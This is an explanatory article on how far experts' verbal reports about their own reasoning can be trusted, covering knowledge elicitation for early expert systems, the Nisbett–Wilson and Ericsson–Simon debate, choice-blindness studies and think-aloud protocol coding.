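# Reliability of Experts' Verbal Reports About Their Own Reasoning

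## Verbal reports and why expert systems depended on them

A verbal report is anything a person says, during or after a task, about the thinking involved in it. Examples include a physician's explanation of how he reached a diagnosis and a chess player's muttering while choosing a move. Psychologists use verbal reports as evidence about how people solve problems, and from the 1970s engineers used experts' reports to build computer programs. People have long disputed how far to trust such reports. The modern dispute began in 1977, when the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly infer the causes of their own judgments. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they attend to while thinking.

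Suppose an engineer is writing a program to diagnose faults in water pumps, and he asks a maintenance specialist how she recognizes a worn bearing. She says that if a pump vibrates and its bearing housing is hot, the bearing is worn. He enters this as a rule, and the program's diagnoses match hers on the first dozen pumps. The thirteenth pump also vibrates and has a hot housing, so the program diagnoses a worn bearing. The specialist correctly says that the bearing is fine and the inlet is partly blocked. When he asks how she knows, she says that the pump was rattling as if it had gravel in it, which is how a pump sounds when it is short of water, and that somebody had greased the bearing that morning, which can make a healthy one run hot for hours. She had not mentioned rattling or recent greasing in the interview. From the interview alone, the engineer cannot tell whether she misdescribed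 her thinking or left part of it out.

### The expert-system setting

An expert system is a program that reaches specialist conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. Around 1980, engineers often wrote this knowledge as if-then rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. One rule entered into MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s for diagnosing and treating infections, was roughly this: if a bacterium is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a classification based on a laboratory stain) and anaerobic, and it came from the patient's blood, and it probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. When prompted to rate the certainty of this conclusion from one to ten, the person entering the rule typed nine. A separate part of the program compares the rules' conditions with the information recorded about the case, applies a rule that fits, adds the result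 to the record, and repeats.

Because the rules are separate from the part of the program that applies them, engineers could reuse that part. The builders of PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disorders, took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and put in 55 rules about lungs. But they could not reuse the knowledge, which researchers increasingly saw as more important. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from the generality of its inference methods. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the group that built MYCIN, describes getting specialist knowledge into the program as the bottleneck in building an expert system.

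Knowledge elicitation means getting an expert's knowledge into a form that someone can write down or program. The person who did this and then encoded the results was called a knowledge engineer, a title Feigenbaum coined by shortening a colleague's phrase, "epistemological engineering". The engineer learned enough of the field's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, agreed with the expert on the relevant concepts, and turned the answers into rules.

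Interviews were the usual source of those rules because the rules were seldom written down. PUFF's 55 rules were in no medical textbook, according to Feigenbaum; they came from one lung physiologist in San Francisco. Algorithms could already derive rules from past cases, but they needed large files of cases recorded in terms suited to solving the problem. Interviews were also quick. PUFF was working after less than 50 hours with the physiologist.

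These engineers tested what experts told them against cases. Feigenbaum thought that much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert cannot state it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." His remedy was to have a second person draw it out over a large number of specific problems. PUFF's builders did this with a hundred patients' cases, adding rules as they emerged and testing them on further cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised, and sometimes frustrated, by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules already in the program. The MYCIN group worked in a similar loop. The expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases to check that it had not broken anything, and the expert then tried new cases until something went wrong.

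R1, a program that worked out how to assemble the parts of a customer's computer order at the Digital Equipment Corporation, shows most clearly how much such a loop could add. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) describes starting with five or six days of tutoring and two manuals that he "read and reread". The prototype handled simple orders correctly but made many mistakes on complex ones. He then showed its output to people who did the job well. When they found a mistake, he located the rule responsible, asked what was wrong with its conditions, and either changed it or split it in two. McDermott's longer account, *The Formative Years*, reports that the prototype had about 250 rules and that the program had about 750 five months later. He was surprised that special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Some of the new rules covered kinds of component that the prototype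 did not handle at all, so the 500 additional rules don't measure how much experts forget to say. But he also noticed that one mistake would typically prompt an expert to supply several rules, including some for related situations that the mistake had brought to mind. The experts could evidently state a good deal that nothing had yet prompted them to mention.

### The history of introspection

Psychologists argued over verbal reports long before anyone built expert systems. In the decades around 1900, trained observers in the laboratories of Wilhelm Wundt at Leipzig and his former student Edward Titchener at Cornell described their own experience under controlled conditions, a method known as introspection. The method ran into trouble when laboratories disagreed. Observers at Würzburg reported thoughts that came with no mental image, Titchener's observers did not, and nobody could check independently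 who was right. The behaviorists, whose program John B. Watson announced in 1913, concluded that psychology should study behavior that anyone can observe. Karl Lashley attacked introspection in a 1923 paper but allowed that it could provide a preliminary survey, as long as "the chain and transit of objective measurement" followed.

In practice the behaviorists always relied on speech. Ericsson and Simon point out that the subject of a standard experiment says "yes", or names the solution to a problem, and that experimenters counted such answers as hard data while dismissing what the same subject said while working them out. Interest in the intermediate steps returned with information-processing psychology, which from the late 1950s treated thinking as a series of operations on stored information. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted models of thinking explicit enough to run as programs,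 and to check a model they needed evidence about what happened between the problem and the answer. They had people talk while proving theorems in logic, and studied the protocols, which are transcripts of verbal reports divided and coded for analysis. Titchener's observers had been expected to describe the contents of their minds. The new subjects' words were instead treated as behavior for a theory to explain, like their reaction times or eye movements, and Ericsson and Simon expressly declined to give them privileged status as direct observation.

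### Five senses of "reliable"

*Interviewing for Knowledge* expresses a typical hope among knowledge engineers, that the interview should yield "complete, accurate, and reliable knowledge". A particular report can have some of these properties without the others, and much of the later argument is between people who have different ones in mind.

A report is veridical if the thinking it describes actually took place, and complete if it includes everything that influenced the judgment. If the pump specialist did judge the first dozen pumps by vibration and heat, her statement was veridical. But if she was also listening for a rattle, it was incomplete, and the engineer's program would fail on the thirteenth pump even though everything she told him was true. A report can also be complete without being veridical. If she had listed vibration, heat, the sound, the fresh grease and the color of the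 oil, but had never looked at the oil, her report would have been complete but wrong about the oil.

Nobody can be expected to give a literally complete report of their thinking. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, found that his subjects could take half an hour to describe one second of experience. An engineer needs to know only what influenced the expert's judgment, but even that may be hard to learn. Kochevar and Johnson, in *Problem Solving is What You Do When You Don't Know*, say that people who develop expert skill typically lose the ability to tell others what they do. If so, the most skilled experts would be the least able to explain their judgments.

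A report can also be accurate about some parts of an expert's reasoning and not others. Experts writing new rules for MYCIN had difficulty choosing the certainty number. Seeing similar rules helped some of them, because they could rank the new evidence against the evidence in those rules. The conditions in such a rule may well have been in a physician's mind while treating a patient, but the number seems to have been worked out when the rule was written.

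Reactivity occurs when having to report on one's thinking changes the thinking or its result. If the engineer has the specialist justify each step as she works, she may start feeling the housings of pumps that she would otherwise have judged by ear. Her report could then be an accurate and complete account of that morning's work but a poor guide to what she does when the engineer is not there.

A person has privileged access when she has information about her own mental process that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. This is different from being right about the process. Suppose a second mechanic has watched the specialist at work and seen the same gauges. Asked how she spots a worn bearing, he too says "vibration and heat", because every apprentice learns it. They may both be right about her, but her answer doesn't show that she used any information he lacked. Ericsson and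 Simon make a related point about subjects who say, when asked, that they used subgoals in solving a problem. A subject could say so without remembering anything. But if the subject immediately names a particular subgoal that suits the problem and fits the other evidence of how the solution went, the answer is much harder to explain except by memory. So if the specialist says that the thirteenth pump reminded her of one she had repaired in the spring, she is probably drawing on information the second mechanic doesn't have, though she may still forget to mention the rattle.

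The last question is whether the rule is true of pumps, which is separate from whether it describes her thinking. She might have taken a good rule from a manual and never used it, or she might describe her thinking accurately and be wrong about bearings. Testing a program's answers helps with this question but provides little evidence on the other four. When PUFF's builders tested it on 150 new cases, its diagnoses agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. That is good evidence for the rules, but it doesn't show whether the physiologist had ever reasoned that way. In R1's formal trial, on 50 orders, six experts found 12 mistakes, and McDermott reports that all but two concerned details finer than the company's human configurers worked out. A rule at that level could be right or wrong about computers, but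 there was hardly any human reasoning for it to describe.

That may be enough for a builder who wants correct answers. MYCIN's designers did not set out to simulate human reasoning. Its rules used the same data a physician would, but its exhaustive search was, according to *NEOMYCIN*, quite unlike the way people reason. The difference began to matter when the Stanford group wanted to teach students with a tutoring program built on MYCIN. They had to reorganize the rules and add an explicit model of how human diagnosticians think.

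### When the person speaks, and about what

The reliability of a verbal report depends partly on its timing, because of how memory works. A think-aloud report, which psychologists also call concurrent verbalization, is speech produced during a task by someone told to voice their thoughts without explaining them. A retrospective report is an account of one's thinking given after the task. Ericsson and Simon use the term heeded information for what a person is attending to at a given moment. Short-term memory holds a few items of it at a time, until newer items replace them. Someone thinking aloud can report these items from short-term memory, and someone who reports immediately afterwards may still have some of them there. Someone who reports later has to retrieve what she can from long-term memory, where similar occasions interfere with one another. A specialist thinking aloud at the thirteenth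 pump might well have said "that's rattling", but if asked in the evening, after thirty pumps, she could sincerely describe the wrong pump.

The other difference is between reporting one episode and reporting what one does in general. A think-aloud report describes the task being done, whereas a retrospective report can be of either kind, and "How do you recognize a worn bearing?" invites the general kind. Ericsson and Simon list several ways in which a person might arrive at an answer. She might know her procedure and recite it. She might generalize from a few occasions she remembers, or work through a remembered problem again and describe what she does this time. Or she might draw on general knowledge of how such tasks ought to be done, in which case her answer may have little to do with how she does them. The engineer cannot tell from the answer which of these she did. Worse, in their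 view, the general question leaves the theorizing to the expert, who is least able to notice its limits, when the investigator should be doing it.

Hurlburt took the preference for single episodes nearly to its limit. His subjects went about their day until a beeper sounded, then described what they had been experiencing at that moment. He did not ask why they were having the experience or whether it was typical of them. He thought that neither side of the dispute had considered reports of this kind, and that they might be more accurate than those the two sides had considered, though he granted that this remained to be shown. But an engineer needs rules, which are general, so somebody has to generalize from the episodes. The builders of PUFF and R1 sensibly asked the expert what was wrong with a particular diagnosis or order, and rewrote the rule themselves.

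## The argument that people infer the causes of their judgments

Asking an expert about one diagnosis at a time helps only if she can tell what led her to it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people mostly cannot. They argued that people often misreport what influenced their judgments, and that outsiders given only a short description of the situation give nearly the same answers as the people who were in it. In their view, the most likely explanation is that both groups apply causal theories, which are general beliefs about what causes a given sort of judgment and which people can apply without observing their own minds. If people answer from causal theories when they are wrong, they probably do so when they are right too, so even a correct report doesn't show that the person had access to the process it describes.

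One of their examples is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, thought of a plausible answer, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room. He may well be right, but anyone else could have given the same answer, apart from the check for enemies.

### Content and process

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished mental content from mental process. Content includes what a person is attending to, what he feels and intends, and what he remembers of his own past. They accepted that he knows more about all this than any observer does. The process is whatever turned the information he had into the judgment he made, and they thought he might have no access to it at all.

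People easily confuse an intermediate result of their thinking with the process that produced it. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson said he knew exactly how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. In their view, the uncle's name was only an intermediate result, and the man still could not say how he had come up with it. By the same reasoning, a pump specialist can know that she heard a rattle and then thought of a blocked inlet, but she is inferring when she says that the rattle made her think of the inlet. If she mentions both the rattle and the inlet, an engineer could still build a usable rule from them.

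They expected reports to be accurate when the influence on a judgment comes readily to mind and is a plausible cause of it, and when there are few other plausible causes. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. They expected the same accuracy from people who are taught explicit rules in their trade and corrected when they stray, such as auto mechanics deciding between ignition and carburetor trouble. They used this to explain why clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had shown some accuracy about the weight they gave each piece of information. On their account, the mechanic's accuracy shows only that he can describe the rules of his trade.

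They also listed influences that people should be especially likely to miss, including the order in which a person sees things, the surroundings, events that did not happen, and signals such as posture and tone of voice, which people have few words to describe. The fresh grease that the pump specialist failed to mention is roughly this kind of context. Reports should be less accurate after a delay, because a person who has forgotten the influence may give a stock explanation instead.

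### Influences that people failed to report

Nisbett and Wilson drew partly on older research and partly on small studies of their own. In one, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, eight of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers in a later word-association task. Students who had memorized "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the eight pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10 to 20 percent. When the experimenters asked the students why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

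When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably affected them. But these reports bore little relation to the actual effects. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was as high as 244 percent of the number estimated to have been influenced.

In two other studies, researchers posing as consumer surveyors in shops asked passersby which of four articles of clothing was the best quality. The researchers were testing whether the smell of the clothes mattered, and found an effect of position by accident. In one study 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favored the right-hand end of the row, and people preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four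 to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected it, nearly everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

People also reported influences that had made no difference. In a study with 152 students, some read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and others read it without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the passage. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact. In the one case where reports were reasonably accurate, people watched a documentary slightly out of focus, and most correctly said that the focus had not affected their ratings. Of those who watched it with a power saw running in the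 hall, 55 percent wrongly said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

### Maier's two cords

Norman Maier ran the best-known of the older experiments in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords in it, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging, and most people could not find it by themselves. After someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. The person typically started building a pendulum within 45 seconds.

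Maier immediately asked people how they had thought of the idea. They said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor reported "imagery of monkeys swinging from trees". Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord and said they had used it.

Nisbett and Wilson doubted the reports of even the third of people who credited the swinging cord. Maier had established that twirling a weight on a cord did not help people solve the problem, and he showed some of them this before he showed them the swinging cord, which did help. All of those people said that the twirling had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson thought people chose the twirling because it seemed the more plausible cause, since a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does.

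Ericsson and Simon interpreted the same data differently. They pointed out, as other writers seldom do, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step also reported the hint, while those who had no memory of the hint said the solution came all at once. In their model, something that leads immediately to the next idea may stay in short-term memory too briefly to leave a reportable trace. On this account, the people who left out the hint had no memory of it to report.

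This accounts well for the omissions, but it doesn't by itself explain the decoy result, in which people named a cause that Maier had found to be ineffective. They correctly remembered seeing the twirling, and they seem to have inferred that it helped. Nisbett and Wilson explain that result better.

### How far the errors go

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. But they also reported that their own predictions were generally no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Most of the things they had expected to influence people did not, and many they had expected to have no effect did. This makes the selection less worrying. It is also mild evidence for their theory, since it suggests that the two psychologists were relying on the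 same causal theories as everyone else.

They also conceded that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, which seems plausible for the shoppers, and that the things they manipulated may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient. The word-pair figures show how much the second point matters. If the average figures held for Tide, a tenth of the students would have said "Tide" without memorizing anything, and a fifth would have said it after memorizing the pair. About half of those who said it after memorizing the pair would therefore have said it anyway, and they may have been right to mention their mothers' laundry. Some of the others may have needed both the word pair and the familiar box, so a student who cited only the box would have given a true but incomplete explanation.

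In a 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller objected that subjects have no way to detect a cause defined this way. The researchers knew that the word pairs mattered because they had compared students who memorized them with students who did not. Each student was in only one group and could not make that comparison. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, seems to parody such designs by concluding that people do not understand their own behavior because they fail to identify the variable that the experimenter manipulated. This is a good objection to the claim that people have no access at all. But an expert interviewed about a single case is in the same position as the student. She can say what she noticed, but she has not observed what she would have concluded if the pump had been quiet. An engineer who needs to know that will have to show her a case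 with a quiet pump.

The stocking study has drawn the most criticism. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that position did not decide the choice. People looked at the stockings from left to right, and they may have followed a simple rule of preferring the current pair if it was as good as the last one. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead to the rightmost pair. Anyone who followed it was judging quality and could correctly say so. Newell and Shanks compare this to a woman who looks at one apartment a day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To demonstrate an unconscious influence, the researchers would have had to show that people denied comparing the stockings one after another, but they didn't ask about that.

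Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested that people were "shopping around" and holding off from the garments they saw first. So the two sides roughly agree about what the shoppers did, but disagree about what counts as knowing it. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, a philosopher asks why the shoppers, if they used such a rule, insisted that one pair was better instead of reporting the rule. He or she answers that identical stockings gave the shoppers no reason to prefer any pair, so they had nothing to find by introspection and made something up. On this view, judging introspection by this case would be like judging color vision in low light, and introspection might be highly reliable when people do have reasons.

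That objection is fair for the stockings but weaker for the nightgowns, which did differ and still showed the effect. Neither objection would help someone predict which pair the next customer would pick. The position of the stockings on the table would be quite a good guide, but the shoppers' comments about quality, however sincere, would be no use.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the case, argues that researchers have treated the psychological causes of a decision as what people should be able to introspect, when the proper target is the process of deciding. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning about a choice and with looking back on it. If this is right, the shoppers' mistakes tell us little about introspection. But the shoppers still answered "why did you choose that one?" wrongly, and knowledge engineers routinely ask that kind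 of question. Sher and Winkielman (2014), commenting on Newell and Shanks's review, accept that evidence of unconscious influence is only as good as the measures of awareness behind it, but think the review understates the amount of such evidence.

### Whether outsiders do as well

People could make all these mistakes by trying and failing to remember what had happened in their minds. Nisbett and Wilson argued that they were instead applying causal theories, and supported this by comparing their explanations with the predictions of outsiders. Bibb Latané and John Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress the more bystanders are present, and that they persistently deny that the others influenced them. When the two researchers described their experiments to people who had not taken part, those people also said that the presence of others would make no difference.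 In the word-pair study, outsiders guessed which pairs would prompt which answers, and their guesses correlated with the students' explanations. The guesses and the explanations both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows designed a study to test the comparison directly. They asked women to read a long file, including a letter of recommendation and an interview report, on a woman applying for a job as a counselor in a crisis center. The researchers varied five factors independently. The file might describe the applicant as physically attractive, give her superb academic credentials, have her spill coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mention that she had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some readers that they would meet her. Each reader judged how likable, intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, then rated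 on a seven-point scale how each factor had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how knowing that someone was quite physically attractive would affect how much they liked her.

The researchers calculated the true effect of a factor by comparing the average judgments of readers who received it with those of readers who did not. They then correlated the readers' reports with the true effects and with the observers' predictions.

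| Judgment | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

As a group, the readers knew very well what had affected their judgments of intelligence but had almost no idea what had affected their other judgments. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, with predictions that correlated .98 with the true effects, and about as inaccurate about the rest. The researchers had expected this pattern. Most people have learned that academic credentials should count toward a judgment of intelligence, but liking has no such accepted rule, and some of the things that influence it are surprising. Earlier research had found, for instance, that people tend to rate someone more favorably if they expect to meet her.

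Nisbett and Wilson drew a stricter test of awareness from this study. Psychologists had usually counted a person as aware of an influence if she reported it correctly. Their test also required her to be more accurate than observers given only a general description of the situation. The readers failed it even for intelligence, despite the correlation of .94. The pump specialist's "vibration and heat" would also fail it.

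The test guards well against crediting people with access they haven't shown, but failing it doesn't show that they lack access. On liking, the readers and observers agreed closely with each other and were both wrong, which is strong evidence that they shared a theory. On intelligence, they agreed because they were both right, which they could have been without sharing a theory. The readers could hardly have beaten .98 even with full knowledge of how they reached their judgments. The fourth step of the argument assumes that they used causal theories for intelligence too, which is a reasonable guess based on what they did elsewhere.

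The figures are also rough, because they compare group averages and cover only five factors. If the coffee put one reader off and amused another, and both knew it, the averages would not show that they knew. Smith and Miller argued that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

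Critics also charged that nothing could prove Nisbett and Wilson's theory false. The charge is partly right. If observers explain a person's judgment as accurately as she does, Nisbett and Wilson conclude that she has shown no access to the process behind it. If she is more accurate than the observers, they can say that she knew more relevant facts. Perhaps she knows from experience that she loathes strangers who slap her on the back. Nisbett and Wilson did predict that such cases would be rare, which can be tested, but comparing her accuracy with the observers' can't show whether she observed the process or just had more facts to reason from.

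Researchers spent the next decade refining the comparison. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how the effort stalled, quoting the psychologist Peter White, who reviewed the work in 1988 and found the tests inconclusive, partly because nobody had clearly defined the distinction between content and process. White thought further refinement would probably be "an empty methodological exercise". Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s in which people outdid observers, and conclude that it is far too strong to say that observers can predict a person's responses as well as the person's own reports can. If they are right, the second step of the argument holds for some judgments but not others, so the argument explains many errors well but gives no general reason to dismiss accurate reports.

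### Reasons for choices people did not make

Invented explanations are hard to tell from genuine ones when nobody knows what a genuine one looks like. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which some explanations could not be genuine. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they then asked for the reasons, and on some of those they had first used a card trick to swap the photographs, so that people were explaining a preference for the face they had turned down.

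People detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps, counting both what they said at the time and what they said in interviews afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness. In a later study, 80 people judged fifteen pairs each, with four seconds for every choice. They had to explain six of their choices, three of which the experimenters had swapped, and they detected 27.5 percent of those swaps.

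The researchers had expected the reasons people gave for swapped faces to be less emotional, less detailed and less certain than those they gave for real choices. In the 2005 experiment, raters who did not know which reports were about swapped faces found no difference on any of these measures. For the later study, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 reports about swapped faces with 228 about real choices. They counted the kinds of words people used and applied latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for comparing the meanings of texts. They found very few differences with either method.

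One person, looking at a face he or she had rejected, said the woman looked very kind and was like a good friend. This may well have been true, and it could reflect privileged access to what the person was thinking while looking at the photograph. But it cannot have been the reason for the choice, because the person had chosen the other face. An expert who says that a case reminds her of an earlier one might likewise be right about the resemblance but wrong that it led her to the diagnosis.

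These experiments establish that a listener cannot rely on fluency, detail or confidence to tell which explanations are genuine. They don't show that people invent the reasons for their real choices, because a true explanation and an invented one can use the same words. A four-second choice between two strangers also differs greatly from the kind of diagnosis that somebody has practiced for years and will have to act on.

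Claire Petitmengin and colleagues replied with *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), which found that people detected more of the swaps after an interviewer had guided them in describing how they had made their choice. This suggests that people can recover more about a choice than they report when simply asked why they made it. Nisbett and Wilson had left room for such a result by acknowledging that their studies did not rule out accurate reports from people who had been coached or who were interrupted partway through the process. But noticing a swap requires only remembering which face one picked, and describing the choice at length could help with that whether or not the description contained the real reasons.

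## The argument that people can report what they attend to

Nisbett and Wilson explained where mistaken explanations come from, but they had no detailed model of what a person has in memory when she answers a question about her thinking. Ericsson and Simon thought a psychologist who records people's words needs a theory of how people produce them, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. They proposed that people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, and that reports mostly go wrong when someone asks for anything else.

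### What short-term memory holds

In their model, information from the senses or long-term memory has to enter short-term memory before a person can talk about it. Short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at once. Some of what passes through it also reaches long-term memory, but forming a new item there takes eight to ten seconds, so a person can permanently forget a passing thought.

Recognition puts only its result into short-term memory. A woman who sees a friend may know who he is within a tenth of a second. The features that distinguish his face never enter her short-term memory, so she can't report them. Remembering by association is slower, and the intermediate steps may pass through short-term memory. So someone trying to remember a name can often say which other names came to mind first.

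Practice can also remove steps from short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes the program run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. An adult who adds 3 and 4 gets 7 straight from memory and has no intermediate steps to describe, whereas a child still counting on her fingers might have several. For the same reason, a novice may be able to report steps that an expert cannot.

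### Three levels of verbalization

A report also depends on how much work the person must do to put her thoughts into words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of this work. At Level 1, she is already thinking in words or numbers and says them. At Level 2, she has to find words for something she is attending to that is not in words, such as an image or a sound. At Level 3, she has to do further thinking. She may have to select thoughts of one kind, as drivers do when an experimenter asks them to name every hazard they notice, or work out something she was not attending to, such as her reason for a move in a puzzle.

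The model makes different predictions for each level.

| Level | Accuracy | Omissions | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: saying words already in mind | True to what she attended to | Few, unless the task is demanding | None |
| 2: putting images or sounds into words | True to what she attended to | More, because the task comes before finding words | Slower, but with the same steps |
| 3: selecting, inferring or explaining | Doubtful if she has to infer the answer | Depends on what she was asked for | May change the steps |

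Level 1 speech adds nothing to short-term memory, so it should not affect what the person thinks of next. Finding words at Level 2 takes time and some mental capacity, so the person slows down or leaves things out. Explaining at Level 3 can bring in information the person would not otherwise have considered, which may change the course of their thinking. The prediction for the first two levels does not always hold. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that thinking aloud changed people's accuracy on two of four tasks.

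Under the model, a report might leave something out because the person never attended to it, attended to it without saying so, or forgot it before being asked. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24. Some problems could only be solved by division, and 47 percent of the people who failed them gave no sign in their protocols that they had tried it. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that people often fail because they don't consider the right operation. That is plausible, but some of them may have considered division without mentioning it, and the researchers acknowledge that such reports can be incomplete.

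### Collecting and coding a protocol

The usual procedure is meant to keep people at the first two levels. *The Think Aloud Method* (van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg, 1994), a textbook for psychologists and knowledge engineers, says the experimenter should ask people to solve the problem and say whatever goes through their minds. The experimenter should not say "Tell me what you think", because they may take it as a request for their opinion. They practice on another problem first, and most talk quite naturally within 15 minutes. After that, the experimenter speaks only when they fall silent, and says only "Keep on talking". Somebody then types out the recording word for word, including the hesitations, and divides it into segments, mostly at the speaker's pauses.

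The investigator also needs a task analysis, which sets out the sequences of steps that could solve the problem. From this he writes a coding scheme describing what a person is likely to say at each step. Ideally, the people who apply the scheme have no stake in the result and code each segment without looking at the ones around it. If they used the order of the segments to decide what each one meant, the investigator could no longer use the protocol to test a prediction about that order.

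Suppose a woman multiplies 36 by 24 in her head while thinking aloud. A coder might divide up her words like this:

| Segment | Words | Code | Step in the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "thirty-six times twenty-four" | Reads problem | None |
| 2 | "so thirty-six fours" | Sets subgoal | Find 36 × 4 |
| 3 | "twenty-four" | Gives result | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| 4 | "carry the two" | Holds a number | Keep 2 for the next column |
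| 5 | "fourteen" | Gives result | 4 × 3 + 2 = 14 |
| 6 | "one forty-four" | Gives result | 36 × 4 = 144 |
| 7 | "um" | No content | None |
| 8 | "seven twenty" | Gives result | 36 × 20 = 720 |
| 9 | "eight sixty-four" | Gives result | 144 + 720 = 864 |

Every number she says belongs to this method, and the numbers come in the right order. She could hardly have said "one forty-four" and "seven twenty" without working them out, so her words are good evidence that she did. But she leaves out some steps: she never says that four threes are twelve, and she reaches 720 without mentioning anything in between. We can't tell from the transcript whether she knew immediately that twice 36 is 72 or worked it out and was too busy to speak.

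The coder also has to consider whether the woman used another method. She could have multiplied 36 by 25 to get 900 and then subtracted 36, but then she would probably have said "nine hundred" and would not have needed 144. The coder will find it harder to rule out that she multiplied 24 by 6 and then by 30, because that method produces the same numbers, including the carried two. Only "thirty-six fours" shows which of these she did. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, suggest 24 times 36 as a practice problem, and their examples of what people say ("carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty") fit both of these methods.

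Other protocols show that people who gave the same answer had used different methods. Van Someren and colleagues describe two psychology students who had to find the son's age in a family of three. The ages added up to 80, and each parent was twice as old as the son. Both students answered 16. One had set up three equations and solved them. The other had guessed ages and adjusted them, rejecting some because they would have made a parent too young when the son was born.

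Arithmetic is an unusually favorable case because anyone can list the steps in advance. An engineer listening to the pump specialist would have to build that list from manuals and her early protocols, then check it against her later ones.

Coding is also slow. Two of Wurgaft's colleagues took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes each to code 50 of the transcripts as diagrams of the operations people had tried. At that rate, all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. A language model coded them in less than two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. Automation doesn't help when people say nothing relevant to the task, and the researchers had to discard 1,240 of the original 6,400 recordings for that reason.

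### Thinking aloud and explaining

Suppose the experimenter asks the woman why she multiplied the numbers that way. She might say that she always starts with the units because it makes the carrying easier. This may be true, but nothing in her transcript corresponds to it, and anyone who had learned the method at school could have said it. While working, she was attending to the numbers. To answer the question, she has to compare her method with others she may not have considered, so her answer counts as a Level 3 report in the model. If she had said "twenty-five would be nine hundred, no, just do it" while working, she would have had a comparison in mind and might remember it.

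In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon relate this difference to psychologist Lev Vygotsky's distinction between inner and social speech. People thinking aloud mostly speak in fragments and rarely correct their slips. Someone explaining her thinking to another person has to fill in what the listener doesn't know, make clear what she is referring to, and check that it all makes sense. Ericsson and Simon argue that having to explain pushes people toward more orderly methods, which are easier to describe. Explaining often improves their performance as well. A teacher may therefore want students to explain themselves, but a researcher who wants to know how they normally think should not ask them to.

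Smagorinsky argued that putting thoughts into speech develops them further. Ericsson and Simon replied that the protocols he used as evidence contained explanations directed at a listener. This may be right, but the defense could easily become circular. If researchers reclassified speech as explaining whenever it changed someone's thinking, no experiment could show that thinking aloud changes thinking. Researchers need to classify speech by the instructions people were given and the words they used before looking at its effects.

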